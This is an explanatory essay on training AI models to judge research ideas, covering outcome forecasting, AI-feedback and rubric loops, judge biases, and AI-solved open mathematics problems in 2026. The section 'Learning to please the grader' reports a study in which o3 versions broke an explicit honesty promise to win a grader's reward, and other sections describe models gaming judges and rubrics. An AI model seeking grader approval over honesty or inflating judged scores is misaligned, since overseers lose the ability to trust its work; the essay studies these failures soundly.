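This is the most relevant test for a lab because it includes failures and rules out leakage, but it is very small. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 12. A model could also beat 50% by always picking the new idea if most of the new ideas won, or always picking the standard method if most of them lost. If the 63.6% is accurate, a lab that used the model to choose between two projects 100 times would pick the better one about 64 times, instead of 50 by chance. That improvement would be worth having when each project takes a researcher three months, though the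 accuracy is well below the 77% on published work.

### Smaller models and newer ones

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether models with eight billion weights could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, with both methods in each pair evaluated on the same benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better method with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy from about 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without training on the task.

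That 77.1% comes from a test whose pairs cover the same years as the training pairs, so the model could learn which techniques were winning in, say, 2021 and apply this to other papers from 2021. A second test used papers published in 2024 or later in fields outside NLP, such as speech synthesis. On those 705 pairs, the trained Qwen3 models scored between 29% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. A model that chose at random but stuck to its choices would get 50%, so these results show little sign of judgement that carries over to new fields. Some of the drop may be because the second test included pairs with close results, which the first had left out.

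The results were better on Wen and colleagues' test set, where one of the small models scored 67.5% without using a search tool or training on any of the test ideas. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining data may include some of the papers those ideas came from. But the model scored at most 20% before further training, so it can't have memorized many of the answers.

Newer frontier models seem to need less help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, then ran the modified programs. One change added a second model and averaged its predictions with the first one's, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models, including the three that had proposed the changes, predicted each new score without seeing the result. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly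 predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the 269 usable changes, and the weakest of the five, Kimi K3, did so for 69%.

Opus 5.5's predictions also explained about half of the variation in outcomes ($R^2 = 0.49$). Under a simple statistical model, a judge's top-ranked idea yields on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain from the best idea, or about 70% for Opus 5.5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which ideas to test first but can't replace testing them.

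Judging these changes is probably easier than comparing two new methods from a description, because the model can see the code and current score of the program being changed. The changes come from old competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants often publish their solutions, so the models may have read about similar ones. But the outcomes include failures, because the team measured every idea that ran successfully, whether or not it was worth publishing.

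### Verdicts without reasons

Several of these teams tried to teach their models to explain a verdict before giving it, and most found this made the verdicts worse. Wen and colleagues' model dropped from 77% to 48% when they fine-tuned it on its own written reasoning. In management, Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before answering. It scored 40.3%, compared with 59.2% for the best model that only named a tier.

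Gong and colleagues see this as a sign that the knowledge is tacit, and that models, like people, pick it up from examples more easily than they put it into words. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning was poor. GPT-4.1 was close to chance before training, so there was little to learn from its explanations. The citation judge does reason before answering, and Opus 5.5's predictions improved when it reasoned for longer.

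The explanations may also have little to do with the verdict. The version of Mule and colleagues' model that did best on Wen's test wrote shorter and shorter justifications. The reason given in some was that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. When a researcher advises against an experiment, a colleague can check whether the reason applies, but if a model just answers "B", the lab can only go by the model's past accuracy.

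### A break with the past

A judge's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do when the field changes. In 2011, most of the leading image-recognition systems relied on hand-designed features. A year later, a deep neural network called AlexNet won the main competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. A judge trained on results up to 2011 would have had little reason to favour it.

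None of the time splits described here tests a change that large. The longest is in Gong and colleagues' study, where a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles rated too many pitches as exceptional because journals had become more selective. Retraining can correct ordinary drift like this.

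Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers gather few citations at first. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit editors' bias towards incremental work. They suggest using the models only to sort submissions, with people reviewing the cases where the models have low confidence. On the tenth of pitches where the models' confidence was highest, they were right 94.6% of the time on average. This approach may not protect an unusual idea like AlexNet, because no person would review it if the model put it in the lowest tier with high confidence.

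Some researchers evaluate models by how well they predict a field's next papers, which penalizes original ideas by design. *IdeaTaste* compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and the models reached only 18% of the human level. Experts also gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no later publication, so there is little reason to think those proposals contain many overlooked breakthroughs.

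A high score on such a test may not mean much either, because a broad forecast is more likely to match something. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1 but also made broader forecasts.

### What the next label costs

Experimental results come closest to ground truth, because the same method should usually win if another team repeats the comparison under the same conditions. Editorial decisions depend on who happened to review the paper, and citation counts depend on what interested other researchers that year. But an experimental result covers only what the experiment tested. It can show that one jailbreaking method beats another on three benchmarks, but not whether either was worth three months of work, while citations and editorial decisions at least reflect somebody's view of what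 matters.

The costs differ enormously. The figures for an expert's forecast and a new experiment follow from what Wen's and Si's teams paid.

| Label | Cost of one more | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two papers' citations | Almost nothing | Months to decades |
| Tier of the journal that published a paper | Almost nothing | Until publication |
| Published experimental result, checked by a student | $5 or more | Until publication |
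| Expert's forecast of a result | About $6 | Nine minutes |
| New experiment by a researcher | About $2,700, plus computing | Up to three months |

Labels from the published record are cheap because others have already paid for the research. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano for about $10 per field, but the articles it learned from represent decades of work by thousands of people. An AI lab can't order more of these articles, and its competitors can use the same ones.

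New outcomes are expensive even at Si and colleagues' rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. At $90 an hour, the median rate AI training platforms advertise for mathematics and science work in the United States, the same 103 hours would cost more than $9,000. AI agents can reduce this cost a great deal when an experiment only requires running code, as Bansal and colleagues' experiments did. They can do little to reduce the cost of an experiment that needs a laboratory or a training run on thousands of processors.

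In Wen's study, the experts' majority forecast was right on 22 of 45 pairs, no better than a coin flip. A lab could buy nearly 500 forecasts from similar experts for the price of one new outcome, but forecasts at that accuracy would give it no information, however many it bought.

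## Can strong models supply the feedback themselves?

A model's verdict costs far less than an expert's opinion or a new experiment. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the open model Gemma 4 26B can grade a thousand answers to medical questions for 45 cents. Training on such verdicts, or *AI feedback*, has made small models better at writing stories, answering medical questions and planning research. But the judging model's scores tend to keep rising after the work has stopped improving. Whether AI feedback can teach frontier judgement depends mostly on whether anything in the process corrects the judge.

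### The self-training loop

Suppose a lab wants a model to propose better experiments. It gives the model a research goal, and the model writes eight proposals. A judge, often a frozen copy of the same model, scores the proposals. The lab trains the model on those scores, then gives it the next goal. After a few hundred rounds, the lab can make the improved model the new judge and start again.

If the judge sees only the proposals, the data-processing inequality applies, and the model can at best learn to make better use of the information it already contains. New information can enter in four ways. The goals may come from material the model hasn't learned from. The judge may have criteria or a reference answer that the proposer can't see. The judge may also run code or an experiment before judging. Someone outside the loop may test the updated model and decide when to stop.

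In Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, people added information by writing a list of principles, which the model used to criticise and rewrite its own answers. The model then chose the better of two answers, and these choices trained a reward model for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric-based rewards back to this method. In 2024, researchers at Meta described *self-rewarding* models, in which one model wrote answers, scored them out of five and trained on the resulting preference pairs. Over three rounds, the model got better at both writing and judging answers, at least by the researchers' measures.

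### Judging can be easier than producing

Many people can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They define a *generation–verification gap* as

$$\text{gap} = \text{quality of the answer a model picks from } N \text{ of its own} - \text{quality of a single answer}$$

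with both terms averaged over many requests. In their test, a model with four billion weights compared every pair of its own short stories and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the picked story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with more stories and with a larger model.

The team then trained the model on its own comparisons. The model wrote eight stories at a time, and a frozen copy of it compared each pair on one criterion, such as plot coherence. Each story earned a reward for its wins, as Scientific Thinker's proposals did. Every 100 steps, the researchers added another criterion from a list they had written. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

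Fiction is a favourable case because consistent reader preference is the relevant measure of a story's quality. But a research proposal can convince its readers and still fail, as many of the AI-written ideas in Si's earlier study did.

Models do have other advantages as judges of research. They are trained on far more papers than any researcher has read, and they can spend as long as necessary on each proposal. They can also write hundreds of proposals, so even a mediocre judge has something good to pick. These advantages help most when the answer follows from existing knowledge that nobody has put together.

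### Rubrics that models write

Experts write many of the rubrics that labs buy, but a model can write them too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models read reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions and write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the criteria.

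In a separate comparison, the team varied the information given to the judge during training. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No guidance, one overall mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
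| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones when the model writing them could see a reference answer. Rubrics written without reference answers still gave two thirds of the improvement over unguided marking. However, the models that wrote the rubrics were much stronger than the one being trained, so part of the improvement came from transferring a strong model's knowledge to a weaker one, and a leading lab has no stronger model to use.

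*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to research. From each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, a model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. One goal was to design a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools more easily. One of its criteria was that the system should work out when to stop making changes. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights wrote plans from the goals alone, and a frozen copy of the model graded them using the criteria.

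The team then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans for 100 new goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time, and rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. This loop did add new information, because the criteria came from finished projects and were not shown to the proposer.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans on feasibility only 36% of the time. They expected its plans to lead to better results, but nobody carried any of them out, and experts did badly at such forecasts in Wen's study. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgements of novelty and value to the researcher who sets the goal, so their method trains tactical taste but not strategic taste.

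A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for rubric training to work. Plesner and colleagues, who include staff of the data vendor Handshake AI, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics using a range of judges. Training with the judge that agreed most with leading models did not always produce the best student. Students trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average within about one point of the best result.

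But a very weak judge left the smallest student worse than before training. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also got worse when it was trained on its own judgments, although these agreed fairly well with those of the leading models. The researchers didn't establish why. Motwani's team got self-judging to work by changing the criteria during training, and Goel's team did so by stopping early, so success may depend on such details. Adding automatic checks also seems to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable questions with rubrics gave better results than using either alone.

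### Tasks and environments that models build

A model also needs tasks to practise on. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical article, there are enough human-made tasks to test a model but far too few to train one. Developers therefore also use models to build environments. A model writes the instructions, the files and the tests, and the tests supply the reward.

*Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that takes a working task and makes it harder, easier or different, depending on the learner's current ability, so that the learner passes sometimes but not always. The system used fewer than three million tokens to produce 100 environments with working tests, and each environment provides rewards that don't depend on a judge's opinion.

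The learner may get used to how the other model writes tasks without getting better at the work. For this reason, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* separates a model's score on generated tasks, which is easy to inflate, from its score on tasks people made. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, concludes that building individual environments doesn't by itself give a model enough varied and reliable experience. Such tests also can't teach strategic taste, because somebody has already chosen the goal.

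### One good idea in ten

Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a judge classifies each idea correctly 60% of the time. Out of 100 ideas, it approves 6 of the 10 good ones and 36 of the 90 bad ones. Only 6 of the 42 approved ideas, or 14%, are good. If a share $b$ of the ideas is good and the judge is right with probability $a$, then

$$\text{good share of approved ideas} = \frac{ba}{ba + (1-b)(1-a)}$$

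If the judge is 77% accurate, 27% of the ideas it approves are good. A lab that tests only approved ideas would need an average of seven experiments to find a good one with a 60% accurate judge and about four with a 77% accurate judge, compared with ten if it picked ideas at random. If each experiment takes months, even the 60% accurate judge is worth using. Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE, and held-out researchers agreed with 77% of TASTE's labels, but those figures are for choosing between two proposals.

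Repeating the selection helps only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. If its errors are independent, a second round at 60% accuracy raises the share of good ideas from 14% to 20%. After six rounds the share is 56%, but the judge has rejected 95% of the good ideas. If the judge makes the same mistakes each time, it approves the same 42 ideas and the share stays at 14%.

Training a model against a fixed judge mostly repeats the judge's mistakes. As the model learns to write only the kinds of ideas the judge approves, the approval rate climbs from 42% to 100%, but the share of good ideas rises from 10% to 14% and stops there. That share may even fall, because a bad idea that sounds good is usually easier to write than a good one. If the model learns to write twice as many of these bad ideas for every good one, only 6 in 78 approved ideas, or 8%, are good. This is a lower share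 than before training, even though the judge now approves every idea.

### When the judge has the same blind spots

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found something very similar with school mathematics questions. A small model answered the questions, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so only about 20% of its answers were correct. Training raised the share of answers the judge approved from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20%. A control version that trained on the correct answers improved slightly and did not inflate the judge's scores.

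Using several judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of three models from different companies still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, even though all three had to approve each one. Training against the panel's verdicts didn't help either. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so when one accepts a wrong answer, the others often will too.

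The damage does have a limit. The approval rate can't exceed the true success rate by more than the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{approval rate} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

A model that is usually right therefore has few chances to mislead its judge. When the model could write out its reasoning, it got about 84% of the questions right before training, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. Judging frontier ideas is more like the main experiment, because most new ideas fail.

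Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. But this works because the judge can solve school mathematics problems. On an unsettled question, its own answer may be no better than the proposer's, and it would reject a correct answer that it hadn't thought of.

Loops with less outside information than this tend to collapse. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the same weights wrote and judged the answers, so the judge changed as the model trained. Without steps to stabilise it, the judge learned to approve almost everything, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own confidence made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding answers that matched the majority of the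 model's other answers worked only for models already specialised in mathematics.

A judge generally does more damage by approving a bad answer than by rejecting a good one, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The model being trained can learn to repeat the bad answer, whereas rejecting a good one loses only one useful example.

### Length, checklists and other biases

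Judges also favour some answers for reasons that have little to do with quality. The same survey lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and a model's own work. Goel and colleagues noticed in early runs that research plans were getting much longer, so they penalised any plan over 750 words.

Rubrics make a judge's standards more specific, but a model can exploit rubrics too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical rubrics and had three leading models recheck the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. In these cases, the answer typically met only part of a criterion or was on the right topic without making the required point. With a stronger judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

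Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both in training and to mark their main HealthBench results, so some of their improvement may be of this kind. But they also reported gains of up to 7% over unguided marking on multiple-choice science questions, which have an answer key.

Even with the stronger judge, training made the answers worse overall. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% avoiding something. Rubrics for research proposals could easily have the same weakness, because requiring a control group and a comparison with earlier methods is much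 easier than writing a criterion that a pointless project would fail.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. This is hard to detect, because a model that seeks approval behaves the same way as one that aims to do good work, as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

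The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task in which each could either finish the work or keep an explicit promise to be honest.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests as training continued. The versions tested had skipped safety training, so these percentages don't describe any released model. However, the researchers expect the problem to grow as labs do more reinforcement learning.

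A model trained for research taste risks learning what its judge likes instead of what makes an idea good. It would earn just as much reward as a model that had learned what makes an idea good, and the two would choose differently only where the judge is wrong. A lab can find the judge's errors on settled questions by looking up the answers, but on frontier questions someone has to run the experiment.

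### Judges that run experiments

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical problem might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, pointed to areas where models have worse judgement than people or can't check themselves well enough. In some AI research, a model can check its idea by running an experiment.

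*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models propose changes to a training program and write the code, and a cluster of processors runs it and returns a score. One task was to improve a method for training a small model in mathematics. The proposing model could see earlier ideas and their scores, and within ten rounds the best idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the standard method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. On a second task, the search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

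Reinforcement learning on the same scores was less successful. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34%, but the best ideas got no better. On the other task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 near the end. Failed programs scored zero, so a safe tweak scored higher on average than an ambitious idea that usually crashed. An inaccurate judge wasn't the problem, because every score came from a real experiment. The training rewarded reliability, but a lab looking for a breakthrough can tolerate many failures to get one very good idea.

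### When the loop improves judgement

Running every idea soon becomes too expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical reinforcement learning run on this kind of research would need 25,600 experiments and cost over $16 million. Instead, they gave GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real experiments and had it predict how much each new proposal would improve a language model's training. These predictions served as rewards for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote the proposals. At three points, the researchers ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and showed it the results. Qwen wrote roughly 24,600 proposals in all, and the researchers ran 100 of them, at about $200 each.

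On new tasks with ordinary language models, the trained model's proposed experiments improved text prediction by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 6.5 for those proposed by its judge, GPT-6 Sol. However, 39% of the trained model's proposals made prediction worse.

The researchers also trained a version in which the judge never received new results. At first the judge ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly, but by the end of training this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance. It overrated one change to an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. The share of proposals for one training program that included this change rose from 30% to 79%, although the change made the results worse in a real run. When the judge received new results, that share fell to 8%, and the judge still ranked at least 61% of pairs correctly throughout training.

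The choice of proposals to run also mattered. When the researchers ran random proposals instead of the judge's favourites, the average improvement was less than two thirds as large. Training is about to reinforce the favourites, so misjudging one of them does the most harm.

A loop can therefore improve judgement with few outside results, if they arrive quickly and cover the ideas the judge rates highest. The judge has to start out better than chance, and the proposals have to stay varied, which Lin and colleagues encouraged by giving a bonus to proposals that differed from the rest of their group. If new experiments are impossible, an independent grader can at least help decide when to stop training. In Goel and colleagues' study, the model's own grades rose throughout training, but a stronger model's grades stopped rising after about 120 steps, so the team used the version from step 100.

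Without outside results, the loop mainly makes a model act on its judge's existing opinions. This is useful when those opinions are sound but the model fails to apply them, for instance if it can state that an experiment needs a control group but often leaves one out. It doesn't help when the opinions are in doubt. Lin's judge could learn from experiments because people had already decided that the goal was better text prediction, which a short training run can measure. The loop could only strengthen the judge's initial opinion about whether that was the right goal.

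## What do AI solutions to open problems show?

In Lin and colleagues' study, the judge stayed accurate only because researchers kept running experiments. An outside check is much easier in mathematics, where a program can confirm whether a finished proof is correct. AI models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. No expert had the answers to sell to an AI company, so these results test whether expertise on unsolved problems has to come from people. What they show depends on who chose each problem, where the key idea came from, what checked the solution and what experts added afterwards.

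### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

Erdős did better by changing the grid's scale. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1 and gives about $8n$ pairs. Larger grids allow better choices than 65, and the number of pairs reaches

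$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Although this improvement is small for any realistic number of points ($n^{0.014}$ doesn't reach 10 until $n$ is about 10⁷¹), a fixed exponent eventually overtakes one that keeps shrinking.

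Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries create more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used established results from algebraic number theory, which few people had expected to matter for a question about points on a plane.

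OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not singled this one out. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

The experts' shared opinion was wrong in this case. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, found the answer surprising and thinks every mathematician in the field had considered the problem. A reward model trained on the experts' opinions would probably have favoured attempts to prove the conjecture, all of which would have failed.

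### The Jacobian conjecture

Suppose three formulas use only addition and multiplication to turn any three numbers into three new ones. The formulas' *Jacobian determinant* measures how much they stretch volume near each point. Where it isn't zero, inputs that are close enough together have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that for any number of variables, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are.

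In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to a counterexample:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables, though it remains open for two.

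Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result in a post on X, which Monash Lens quotes in its headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the formulas. These credits don't show how much Alpöge guided the search. Other people posted checks in the proof checker Lean on the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result in another proof checker, Isabelle.

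Trying formulas at random would almost certainly not have worked. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero, while each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians later found a geometric reason for the counterexample. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear expression, so three different inputs give the same output. Tao shows how to turn this multiplication into a map with three variables, but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why one step works. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

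### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains this hypothesis with a puzzle about switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem, called 3-SAT, is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules.

Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Researchers had found methods that avoid trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially, like $c^n$ for $n$ switches with some $c$ above 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this exponential growth, and computer scientists have since used the assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

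Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026), part of his blog. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the time eventually falls below $c^n$ for every $c$ above 1. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm with no human input while writing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. Since two companies' models succeeded independently, luck is an unlikely explanation.

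Both results come with formal proofs in Lean. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it has no practical use.

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and present its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The company didn't pay them for this. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before the announcement. The team plans to set up a working group to write a proof that people can follow in full. It also plans an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person one in 2027. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

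### The cheapest network

An engineer has a list of possible cables between towns, each with a price, and wants the cheapest set that connects every town. This is the minimum spanning tree problem. One simple method goes through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one unless it would complete a loop. It always gives the right answer, but it requires sorting the cables by price, and doubling the length of a long list more than doubles the sorting time.

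An algorithm can't be faster than *linear* time, where doubling the list doubles the work, because it has to look at every cable. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices. The best algorithm without randomness took linear time multiplied by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor had been a major open problem for decades.

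*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presented its algorithm in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified the argument and then simplified it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper written with AI assistance, cited the result before the end of the month.

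| Problem | Who chose it | Source of the key idea | What checked it | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős posed it, and OpenAI included it in a batch | An OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians | An explanation and a value for $\delta$ |
| Jacobian conjecture | Akhil Mathew prompted the question | Claude Fable, with an unknown amount of guidance | A short calculation, Lean and Isabelle | A geometric explanation |
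| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Impagliazzo and Paturi posed it, and the companies presumably chose it | Models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean | A more readable version |
| Minimum spanning tree | A long-standing problem that the three authors took up | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors | A simpler proof |

Khanna and his co-authors still needed expertise to verify the proof. But many more people can follow a proof in their field than could have found it, so the expertise needed for verification is less scarce.

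### How often models succeed

Famous successes don't show how often models fail. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from a model that, according to Aaronson, it had tried on about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9%, with an average of roughly three hours of computing per problem solved. Some results had no formal proof, and OpenAI withdrew one, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error. None of the 372 settled whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science.

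Solving 9% of a field's open problems in three hours each would be astonishing for a human specialist. But OpenAI could only use problems that mathematicians had already written down, so the figure doesn't show how models would do on questions nobody has stated precisely.

### Why a proof checker is such a good training signal

A proof in Lean is a file that states a theorem and then gives every step in a formal language. A small program at the centre of Lean checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. A typical check takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer.

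With a proof checker, a lab can train a model on a theorem that nobody has proved. Exam questions require an author who knows the answer, and preference pairs require an expert who can recognise the better proposal, but a proof checker requires neither. Checkers also make a low success rate tolerable, because they accept only correct proofs. A mediocre judge, by contrast, approves mostly bad ideas when good ones are rare.

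Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned in this way. Its developers used a language model to translate a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and training reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice if the new statement made sense.

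Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the unit-distance model's ability came from such training. The company describes it as a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics.

Proof checkers can also check proofs that are too long for a person to read. In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, a mathematician would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it.

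Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem would also pass. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation. The Lean version has a weaker speed limit than the paper's, but it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Checking the match takes expertise, but only the statement and its definitions need to be checked, and these are usually far shorter than the proof.

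Another limitation is that a failed proof earns no credit in Lean, however promising it is. If a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing a success, and the model learns nothing from a group without one. Labs therefore have to train mostly on easier theorems and hope that the skill carries over to open problems, as the results of 2026 suggest it often does.

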